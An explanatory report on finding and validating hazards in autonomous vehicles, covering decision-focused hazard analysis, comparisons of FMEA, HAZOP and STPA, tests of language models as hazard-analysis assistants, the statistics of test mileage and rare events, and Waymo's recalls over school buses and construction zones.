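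Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York have developed a hazard search that focuses on an autonomous system's decisions. It is a separate stage in the longer safety process described in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They accept that a mistaken world model can cause an accident, but hold that the decision ultimately determines whether a scenario ends safely.

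The team begins with a model of the operating domain and lists everything in it that the shuttle may interact with. Pedestrians and passengers are obvious entries, but Hawkins and colleagues also want "non-mission interactions", meaning contact with things that play no part in the task, such as a loose dog or an icy patch. Their shuttle bus example lists children and adults separately, because a single entry for "people" would hide differences that affect safety.

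The team then breaks the scenario into steps. The scenario might start when the crossing comes within sensor range and end when the shuttle has passed it. At some steps the shuttle needs to know something, and the team writes these as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is anyone on the crossing?" Other steps are decision points, such as whether to continue, slow down or stop.

For each decision point, the team combines what is really there with what the shuttle believes is there and works out the result of every option. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a robot that meets an object in its path. A version for the shuttle looks like this:

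| Person on the crossing? | Shuttle believes there is? | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | No collision, may obstruct traffic |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | No collision, may obstruct traffic |
| No | Yes | No collision | No collision | Following vehicle may hit the shuttle |
| No | No | No collision | No collision | Following vehicle may hit the shuttle |

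The top row contains two collisions even though the shuttle's perception is perfect, so better sensors would not prevent them. Stopping has a drawback in every row, which designers can easily forget when they treat it as the safe default. The team can also record what would make an outcome worse. In the York examples, a robot that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could increase the speed of the impact.

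The team records the results in a fixed form that gives the scenario, the state of the environment and the decision. One entry would read "the shuttle is approaching a crossing, a person is on it, and the shuttle continues at its current speed". The form leaves out the shuttle's estimate of its surroundings, because Hawkins and colleagues treat an error in that estimate as a possible cause rather than part of the hazardous scenario. One entry therefore covers a dead camera, fog, the laundry trolley and any cause that nobody has thought of yet. An independent, experienced reviewer then checks the list, or the team runs simulations to look for outcomes it got wrong.

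The yes-or-no questions keep the analysis manageable, but they lose information. The shuttle may detect the woman and still be wrong about her speed or whether she wants to cross. The tables also grow quickly. Each yes-or-no fact has four combinations of reality and belief, so with three options, one fact gives 12 cases, two give 48, and five give 3,072. Hawkins and colleagues promise fuller examples from planned case studies. Until then, the argument for their approach is that it is systematic, without a measured count of the hazards it finds.

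### Do the methods find different hazards?

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three older methods: fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Participants applied them to systems for train doors, collision avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and the researchers assessed the resulting safety requirements. On average, STPA was 12% more effective than FMEA and 21% more effective than fault trees, and both differences were statistically significant. STPA also took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. Participants found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

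*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system, which brakes a car when it gets too close to something ahead, and found similar results. An earlier STPA study of such a system, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman, 2014), found 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step, with what it called a moderate level of effort. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, however, favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from the loss or malfunction of each function.

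These studies support a modest advantage for STPA in software-heavy systems, though it may disappear when experienced people do the FMEA. A careful analyst can include software misbehaviour in an FMEA even though the method doesn't prompt for it, which may explain the similar results on the collision avoidance system. The studies have two larger limitations for this report. They include systems such as anti-lock brakes and train doors, which don't navigate streets on their own. They also count the requirements participants wrote down, which may have little to do with the hazards that later injure people.

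Specialists are less satisfied with existing methods than the scores suggest. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, summarise the conclusions of two earlier meetings, the second with 49 participants from 39 organisations. The experts judged many methods inadequate because they do not model hardware, software and people together. This is expert opinion, not measurement, but it fits the control room example, where the hazard arises from the interaction between the video link, the planner and a person.

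### Language models as assistants

All these methods require long lists and many hours of expert time, so engineers have tried using large language models for the work. The results vary with the task and with how researchers score them.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, each produce a complete HAZOP worksheet from the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The cheapest worksheet cost about one cent, and the most productive model wrote an average of 34 scenarios. An engineer would therefore receive a long, cheap and professional-looking document in which most entries are wrong. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures for staff,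 with few changes to the equipment.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results with a narrower task. They gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. However, 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, and the annotators accepted all 22. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues rightly argue that a loss scenario need not link to a control action, but a satellite's data link has no place in an analysis of wheel brakes. The high score seems to reflect how reasonable each scenario sounded by itself.

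The model was also useful for matching hazards with losses. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked it to do this, it found every link in the handbook's five examples and at least one missing from the handbook, between unnecessary radiation exposure and physical injury. The examples are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

In the largest test, *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 industrial analyses by certified engineers, all about a malfunction in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, the driving situation and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk and a risk classification. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was 0.200 out of 1.

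The models' typical error was to leave out the surroundings. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model's version had a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues count this as an omission. But the scenario as they summarise it doesn't mention a slope, so the engineers may have been using knowledge that nobody had given the model. This makes the low score weaker evidence against the models, and it shows how much of an expert analysis may come from outside the written description.

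The risk classifications were poor as well. ISO 26262 assigns a safety integrity level from A to D, or none if ordinary quality management is enough. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A handful of fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Many errors came from misjudging whether a driver could still prevent the harm. The most dangerous mistake was to assign no level to a case that needed one. The models made this mistake in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when asked to write out their reasoning first.

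Some failures come from the software around the model. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that tools without explicit safeguards cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record linking a prompt to its result. Their own tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply, so it can't skip one. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

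An imperfect assistant could still be valuable if it catches what people miss. Suppose engineers working alone find 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%, and their misses are independent. Together they would find

*1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85*

or 85%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this case. It holds that the errors of an advisory model have little to do with human fatigue or inattention, so a model with mediocre accuracy can still improve safety.

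Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, thinks the calculation fails when engineers read the model's draft first. Siddique estimates that they then spend 60% to 70% of their time checking what is on the page, and they search less for what is absent. If that lowers their own success from 70% to 40%, the combined figure falls to 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.70, which is no better than the engineers working alone. These percentages are estimated parameters in a theory, not findings. The closest evidence the paper cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Consultants aren't safety engineers, but the remedy is easy enough to adopt without waiting for a better experiment, because engineers need only write their own list before asking the model what they have missed.

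### What the description leaves out

People and models both search for hazards by working from a description. FMEA uses a list of parts, HAZOP a set of intended flows, STPA a control structure, and SACE a model of the operating domain. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can guarantee a slot for every controller in the diagram, but it creates none for controllers the diagram omits.

Suppose that on some mornings a hospital porter stands at the crossing and holds up a hand to stop traffic because an ambulance is about to reverse out of a side entrance. The porter is then in effect one of the shuttle's controllers. If the description omits porters, the FMEA has no part to examine, the HAZOP has no flow from the porter to the planner, and the STPA has no command to consider. The SACE table gives the wrong answer, because the shuttle correctly detects that nobody is on the crossing, and the bottom row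 lists no collision from continuing in that case. An independent reviewer could check every cell and find no mistake in the reasoning.

In defense of these methods, the description can be revised. A guide word such as "as well as" may lead someone to ask who else could give the shuttle an order, and a team that included a porter would soon ask this. A broadly worded hazard, as in the SACE form, also covers many causes that nobody has listed. The porter case is harder because the hazard itself depends on something missing from the description.

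Automated searches can explore a description much faster than a team. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to generate layouts for a simulator and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. This search can find combinations of clutter, narrow passages and blocked views that no engineer would have tried. But the layouts consist of symbols on a grid, so the search will never place a porter with a raised hand at the crossing if there is no symbol for one.

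Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking the list of scenarios against field data, because data from real streets can contain events that nobody planned. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling every segment of a fleet's logs with one of 21 driving behaviours and the conditions at the time, which would show engineers which combinations the fleet has rarely met. With only these labels, the porter could still be labelled "pedestrian waiting at the kerb", so somebody has to watch the recording to see that the raised hand meant something. Other operators may never hear of the event, because, as Siddique notes, companies usually keep their incident records to themselves for fear of liability.

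## How much can testing reveal about situations nobody listed?

A hazard search covers only what somebody has described, but a test drive on a public road can also reveal situations nobody listed. If the hospital shuttle drives its route for long enough, it will meet the porter with the raised hand. It is hard to know how long the test must be, and what the makers may conclude from a long drive on which nothing went wrong.

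### What a faultless record proves

Suppose that collisions happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving T kilometres without one is then

*P(no collision) = e^(−λT)*

If the shuttle has driven T kilometres without a collision, a high λ would make that record very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out every λ that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The limit lies where e^(−λT) = 0.05, which means that λT = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so that

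*λ < 3/T, approximately*

To show with 95% confidence that collisions happen less than once in D kilometres, a shuttle has to drive about 3D kilometres without one. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) applied this rule to New York's medallion taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had one fatal or serious crash per 134 million miles. A driverless replacement would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it had them no more often, which is about as far as the entire taxi fleet drove in five months.

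Testing for ordinary collisions takes less driving. FiveAI, a British developer of driverless cars, cites official figures of 327 billion vehicle miles and 137,000 reported accidents in the United Kingdom in 2016. That is about one accident per 3.85 million km, so the shuttle would have to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to show that it matches this rate. At 20 km/h for 12 hours a day, this would take one shuttle 131 years and a fleet of 20 more than six years. A single collision would raise the upper bound on the accident rate to 4.74/T and the required distance to about 18 million km.

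Good vehicles would also often fail the test. A shuttle exactly as safe as the benchmark has only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a collision. One ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four.

The best-known calculation for deaths is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For comparison, Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target and a safety factor of two,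 and arrives at 844 million miles.

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars have fatal crashes at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Safer cars are harder to measure because they produce fewer events. Injury rates take much less driving to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million injury-free miles are enough.

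Society may also want machines to do much better than people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) suggests a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers, and estimates that about 30 billion miles of data would be needed. The factor of three in the zero-failure rule would raise this to 90 billion miles.

### When earlier kilometres stop counting

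The rule treats every kilometre as a new sample from the same situation, which is true only if the system and its surroundings stay the same and the test routes represent the routes the vehicle will drive in service. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Koopman (2025) adds that the human crash rate used for comparison is hard to determine.

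Monthly updates would ruin the shuttle's test if each one reset the count of kilometres. Twenty shuttles drive about 144,000 km in a month, which can show at best that they have less than one collision in 48,000 km. In practice, most updates leave most of the behaviour unchanged, so kilometres driven before an update still provide some evidence. But to use that evidence, the makers need to argue separately that the update did not affect the behaviour in question, which is difficult with a learned model.

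Unrepresentative routes can make a test just as misleading. Suppose 1% of the 11.5 million collision-free test kilometres were in fog. Those 115,000 km show only that the shuttle collides in fog less than once in about 38,000 km. If the operator moves it, with the same software, to a town with fog on 20% of the distance, fog alone could cause a collision every 192,000 km, which is 20 times the rate that the test appeared to rule out.

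### Many rare surprises

Makers also test-drive vehicles to find problems they can fix. Koopman argues that how much this helps depends on whether the risk comes from a few common kinds of surprise or from a great many rare ones. A surprise here is a situation the vehicle handles unsafely. In a hypothetical example, a car meets surprises equally often in two cities, and engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it.

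| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| All surprises together | Once in 10,000 miles | Once in 10,000 miles |
| Kinds seen in a million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises after the fixes | Practically none | Once in 10,100 miles |

In City A, the chance of missing a particular kind of surprise in a million miles is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. In City B, the chance of seeing it is 1 − e^(−0.01), or just under 1%, so a million miles of testing and fixing removes about 1% of the risk. Koopman (2018) made the same argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. In that example, a billion miles of testing and fixing increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01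 million.

Halving the risk in City B takes 69 million miles and 5,000 fixes. Each fix changes the system, so the failure-free record that the zero-failure rule requires must restart after the last fix. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), it could be impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until the system fails and then fixing it if there is a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare events that together account for much of the risk.

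Only data can show whether real streets resemble City B, and a 2018 slide by Koopman had a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The best reason to expect a resemblance is that ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps too few examples of this combination.

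The weakest assumption in the argument is that each fix prevents only one kind of surprise. Suppose that each fix in City B also prevents 99 related kinds. For example, after seeing a mattress in the road, engineers might teach the car to avoid any large unknown object. The 10,000 kinds then form 100 groups, a car meets each group about once in a million miles, and a million miles of testing removes 63% of the risk instead of 1%. Developers do look for such groups. *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, from Mobileye, which makes driving systems for cars, describes a tool that takes a failure, proposes a cause and searches the company's recordings for similar scenes. Mobileye doesn't use the tool for "black swan" combinations because it considers them unrealistic to train against.

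A fix may also resolve only some failures of the kind it targets. Koopman warns that retraining on a known case may fail, and suspects that this is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, which learn to drive as a whole instead of in separate stages. How far a fix generalises probably matters more than the number of miles driven, which doesn't measure it.

### Estimating what is still unseen

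Suppose now that the engineers in both cities drive the whole million miles before they fix anything. Each team then logs about 100 surprises, so the total doesn't show which city it is in. The number of repeats does. The statistical method for using them goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. Turing, as *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts, wanted to check only some of the possible words and estimate how likely a new one was to turn up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

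*chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of surprises seen*

This works because an entry picked at random from the log has no match among the other entries only if its kind appeared once. In City A, each kind appears about ten times, so the estimate is close to zero. In City B, about 99 of the 100 surprises are one of a kind, so the estimate is 99%. The engineers in City B can therefore tell that their testing has barely begun to cover the possible surprises, even though they cannot name any that it has missed.

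As *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes, the estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the underlying population, but it varies a lot in small samples. A guarantee is much weaker than an estimate. With n surprises in the log, the 95% confidence bound discussed in *The Voice of Optimization* adds a margin of

*(2√2 + √3) × √(ln 60 ÷ n)*

For n = 100, the margin is 0.92. Even the engineers in City A, who had no one-off surprises, could guarantee only that the chance of a new kind is below 92%. To cut the margin to one percentage point, they would need about 850,000 surprises. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible population, and the actual error will usually be much smaller.

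For rare dangers, however, even a small error in percentage points may be too large. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 is off by less than one percentage point, but it understates the risk by a factor of ten. Ohannessian and Mossel, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can reliably learn the probability of unseen outcomes to within a small relative error without further assumptions about their distribution.

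Another approach is to choose a frequency and show that the data contain everything at least that common. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) does this with the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. For categories that each make up at least one in 1,000 traffic scenarios, about 9,900 recorded scenarios are enough for 95% confidence that every category appears, even in the worst case of 1,000 equally rare categories. The result does not cover rarer categories. A category that makes up one in a million scenarios has about a 1% chance of appearing in those recordings.

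Engineers may also worry about situations they have seen too rarely to trust the system to handle. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing estimation from states with no examples to states with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. If the threshold were above two, a shuttle that had encountered two people on crutches would still count as untested in that situation.

All these methods assume that the population they sample from stays the same, but a city changes. If electric scooters arrive next spring, an estimate based on this year's log cannot account for them. The methods also depend on how someone sorts the events into kinds. If the porter is labeled as an ordinary pedestrian, the log contains no surprise. If the labels are very specific, every event is its own kind and the estimate is always close to 100%.

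### Counting hazards instead of collisions

Most hazardous behaviour harms nobody, which is partly why collisions are rare. Engineers can therefore do much less test driving if they count hazardous behaviour instead of collisions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) examines an example from ISO 21448, in which engineers start from a tolerable rate of harm and work back to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. They use the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody controls it, and that the harm is severe.

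In the invented shuttle example used earlier, one in a hundred objects the shuttle fails to detect is a person, and the attendant fails to brake in time one time in ten, so one undetected object in a thousand leads to a collision with a person. If the council tolerates one such collision in 10 million km, it can tolerate one undetected object every 10,000 km. Under the zero-failure rule, the shuttle then has to drive 30,000 km without failing to detect an object, instead of 30 million km without a collision.

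The reduction in testing depends entirely on the two fractions. The 2023 paper objects that such probabilities depend on the system and need their own validation, or at least a reason for treating them as independent of the system. They also vary by street, and on a busy shopping street, where the object is a person one time in ten, the shuttle would need ten times as much testing.

Removing the attendant multiplies the distance by ten again, so makers need more evidence when a machine takes over a decision. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, makes the same point about driver assistance. A driver can correct a car that drifts gently out of its lane, so a maker might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that a field test can demonstrate. At Level 3 and above,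 the driver is only a limited fallback, so the components that detect danger and react to it have to meet much higher requirements.

### Simulation

Engineers can repeat a rare event in a simulator as often as they like. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, gives the example of a vehicle following another that brakes abruptly. Random tests would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving, so DNV looks for ways to concentrate on the dangerous cases and still estimate how often they occur in normal operation.

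Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the shuttle hits it in 2% of those cases. Random testing would produce, on average, one collision in 5 million encounters. If the engineers instead simulate 10,000 encounters that all include violent braking, they will see about 200 collisions, which lets them estimate the 2%. They can then multiply it by 1 in 100,000 to get the collision rate across all encounters, but they need data from real traffic to know how often violent braking occurs.

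The 2% may also be wrong. The shuttle's stopping distance of about 8 metres assumes good grip. If wet leaves reduce its braking from 3 to 2 m/s² and the simulator doesn't model leaves, the real distance is 10.5 metres. The shuttle could then hit a woman 9 metres ahead, even though it stops in time in every simulated run. Koopman also reports experiments in which blur, defocus and haze caused significant problems for image-recognition networks, so slightly unrealistic simulated camera images could hide a weakness or create one that doesn't exist in reality.

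Engineers can look for such errors by replaying recorded drives in the simulator and checking whether the simulated shuttle detects the same things and stops in the same places as the real one. Good agreement on a thousand dry days supports the simulator's results for dry days, but it is weak evidence about a flooded dip, because simulating one requires a model of water that none of those comparisons tested.

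In an open context, a simulator may not contain everything that matters. Koopman notes that simulation, like testing on a closed track, covers only what somebody has thought of. Simulation is more useful after something unexpected has happened on a real street. Burton proposes reconstructing such events and creating many variations of them. Engineers who have seen one porter could simulate porters in different clothes, in the rain, or half hidden by a van, which can also help them make one fix cover more cases.

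### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate from them. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. For the shuttle, engineers could record how many seconds it had to spare in each encounter and study those in which it had less than one second. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values approximately follow a known family of curves, called generalised Pareto distributions. The chance that a near miss of this kind becomes a collision is then

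*(1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)*

where σ, in seconds, describes the spread of the near misses and ξ describes how quickly the tail of the curve thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−1/σ). Suppose the shuttle has 400 near misses in 100,000 km and σ is 0.1 seconds.

| Value of ξ | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | None |
| 0 | One in 5.5 million km |
| 0.1 | One in 256,000 km |

With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05. If the engineers' best estimate is zero, the 95% confidence interval includes all three rows, so their data are consistent both with a shuttle that never collides and with one that is 15 times worse than the British benchmark.

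Assuming a convenient probability curve would hide this uncertainty. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared recorded driving by people and by automated vehicles with the normal distribution (the bell curve). The bell curve did not fit deviations of more than five standard deviations, and a curve with a heavier tail described them much better. This finding is about the size of deviations in driving behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether there are many rare kinds of surprise.

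Extrapolation also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable when the shuttle detects pedestrians but brakes a little late. But when the classifier mistakes the woman and her laundry trolley for a parked cart, the shuttle doesn't brake at all, and records of thousands of slightly late stops don't show that failure. In an open context, an unlisted cause can lead to a collision without any earlier near misses of the same type.

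### What engineers already believe

Bayesian methods, unlike the zero-failure rule, take into account the years of analysis and track testing that a vehicle has usually been through before its first road test. Engineers state how confident they are before road testing, then update that confidence with the miles driven. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a small part of what they believe and assume the least favourable case for the rest.

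Suppose they are 90% sure that a car is far safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the car's death rate is just above the human rate of λ = 1.09 per 100 million miles. The odds at the start are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. After n miles without a death they are 9 × e^(λn) to 1, because a clean record is nearly certain for the far safer car and has a probability of only e^(−λn) for the other. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so

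*n = ln(19/9) ÷ λ ≈ 69 million miles*

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this figure with the 275 million miles in the RAND study. The reduction comes from the initial 90% confidence. Engineers who start at 50% need 270 million miles, almost as many as with no prior belief. Once deaths occur, the conservative method also requires far more miles than the other methods, 10 to 20 times as many in a comparison that assumed 43 deaths.

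The initial 90% is the vulnerable assumption. If engineers reach it by adding up the risks from hazards they have identified, it leaves out every hazard they have missed. They could lower the figure to allow for this, but they have no obvious way to decide by how much.

### Redundant sensors

Another way to reduce the data is to design the vehicle so that one mistake isn't enough to cause harm. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect a pedestrian. Engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them respectively. After an allowance for the small sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same person:

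*p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵*

Engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate if they tested the whole car, so the design cuts the data they need a hundredfold. The reduction grows as the sensors improve. If each sensor missed one pedestrian in 10,000, the car would miss about three in 100 million, and testing the whole car would take more than 3,000 times as many encounters as testing the sensors.

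As in the shuttle's fault tree, the multiplication is valid only if failures are independent. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis, but their full framework also includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. Suppose that wet snow covers two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The car would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, and the 1,000 recorded encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. To show by testing alone that joint failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters, the engineers would need 300,000 encounters without one, which is more data than the redundant design was supposed to save.

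Physical differences between sensors can support the claim that they fail independently when the cause is known. Darkness, for example, blinds a camera but not a radar. In an open context, sensing channels can also fail together from causes nobody has listed, in software as well as in the sensors. If engineers trained the camera and lidar classifiers on recordings from the same streets, those recordings may not have included a person behind a laundry trolley, and both classifiers could report a cart. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain a perception system will meet its requirements under every new combination of conditions. BMW restricted its system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where engineers have far fewer shared causes to investigate than on a street outside a hospital.

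## What has happened when deployed vehicles met conditions they could not handle?

Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Over the next sixteen months, the company filed recalls because the cars had passed stopped school buses, entered flood water and driven into closed freeway lanes. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Waymo owns the cars, so it can then carry out the recall by sending them new software or restricting where they drive, without bringing them back to a garage.

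The recall reports are unusually good evidence about open contexts because they give dates, causes and numbers of vehicles, but they are one company's account of its own failures. In each case, the engineers may have missed the condition, or known about it and handled it badly, or something may have changed after they released the car. A better hazard search would help mainly with conditions they had missed.

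### School buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side to tell other drivers to stop while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver on board approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and away down the other side.

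NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo's engineers identified a cause the same month. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, the cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This did not cause the behaviour until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

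The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already installed corrected software on all of them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic tickets for this behaviour and no collisions.

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. At two million miles a week, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles before Waymo finished the repair, or about 1.5 million miles per citation. If citations came at a constant rate, a million-mile test of the August software would have had about an even chance of producing no citations. The 100 million miles driven before August could not reveal the fault, because the earlier software didn't behave this way. This case closely fits Koopman's warning that an update may invalidate earlier experience.

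Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the repair. Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026 using cameras on its buses, and Education Week (2026) reports that the incidents continued after the recall. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. A pause would have prevented most of these encounters without a software change, but customers would have lost the service at busy times of day.

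The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of one later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car went by, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

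The November repair was for cars that wrongly decide to clear the way. In January, the car stopped and requested help, then moved off after a person gave the wrong answer. A better ranking of the two rules would probably not have prevented this incident, though the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

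Both statements can be true, and the repair may have helped a good deal. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before the repair was complete and 60 in the following 50 weeks. The rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.2, even though most incidents came afterwards. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny (2026), which read the filing. Waymo's reply also has a weakness, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, and the months since March include the long summer holiday.

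### Closed ramps and construction zones

In 2025 Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

A month later Waymo had to restrict freeway driving again. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

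In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

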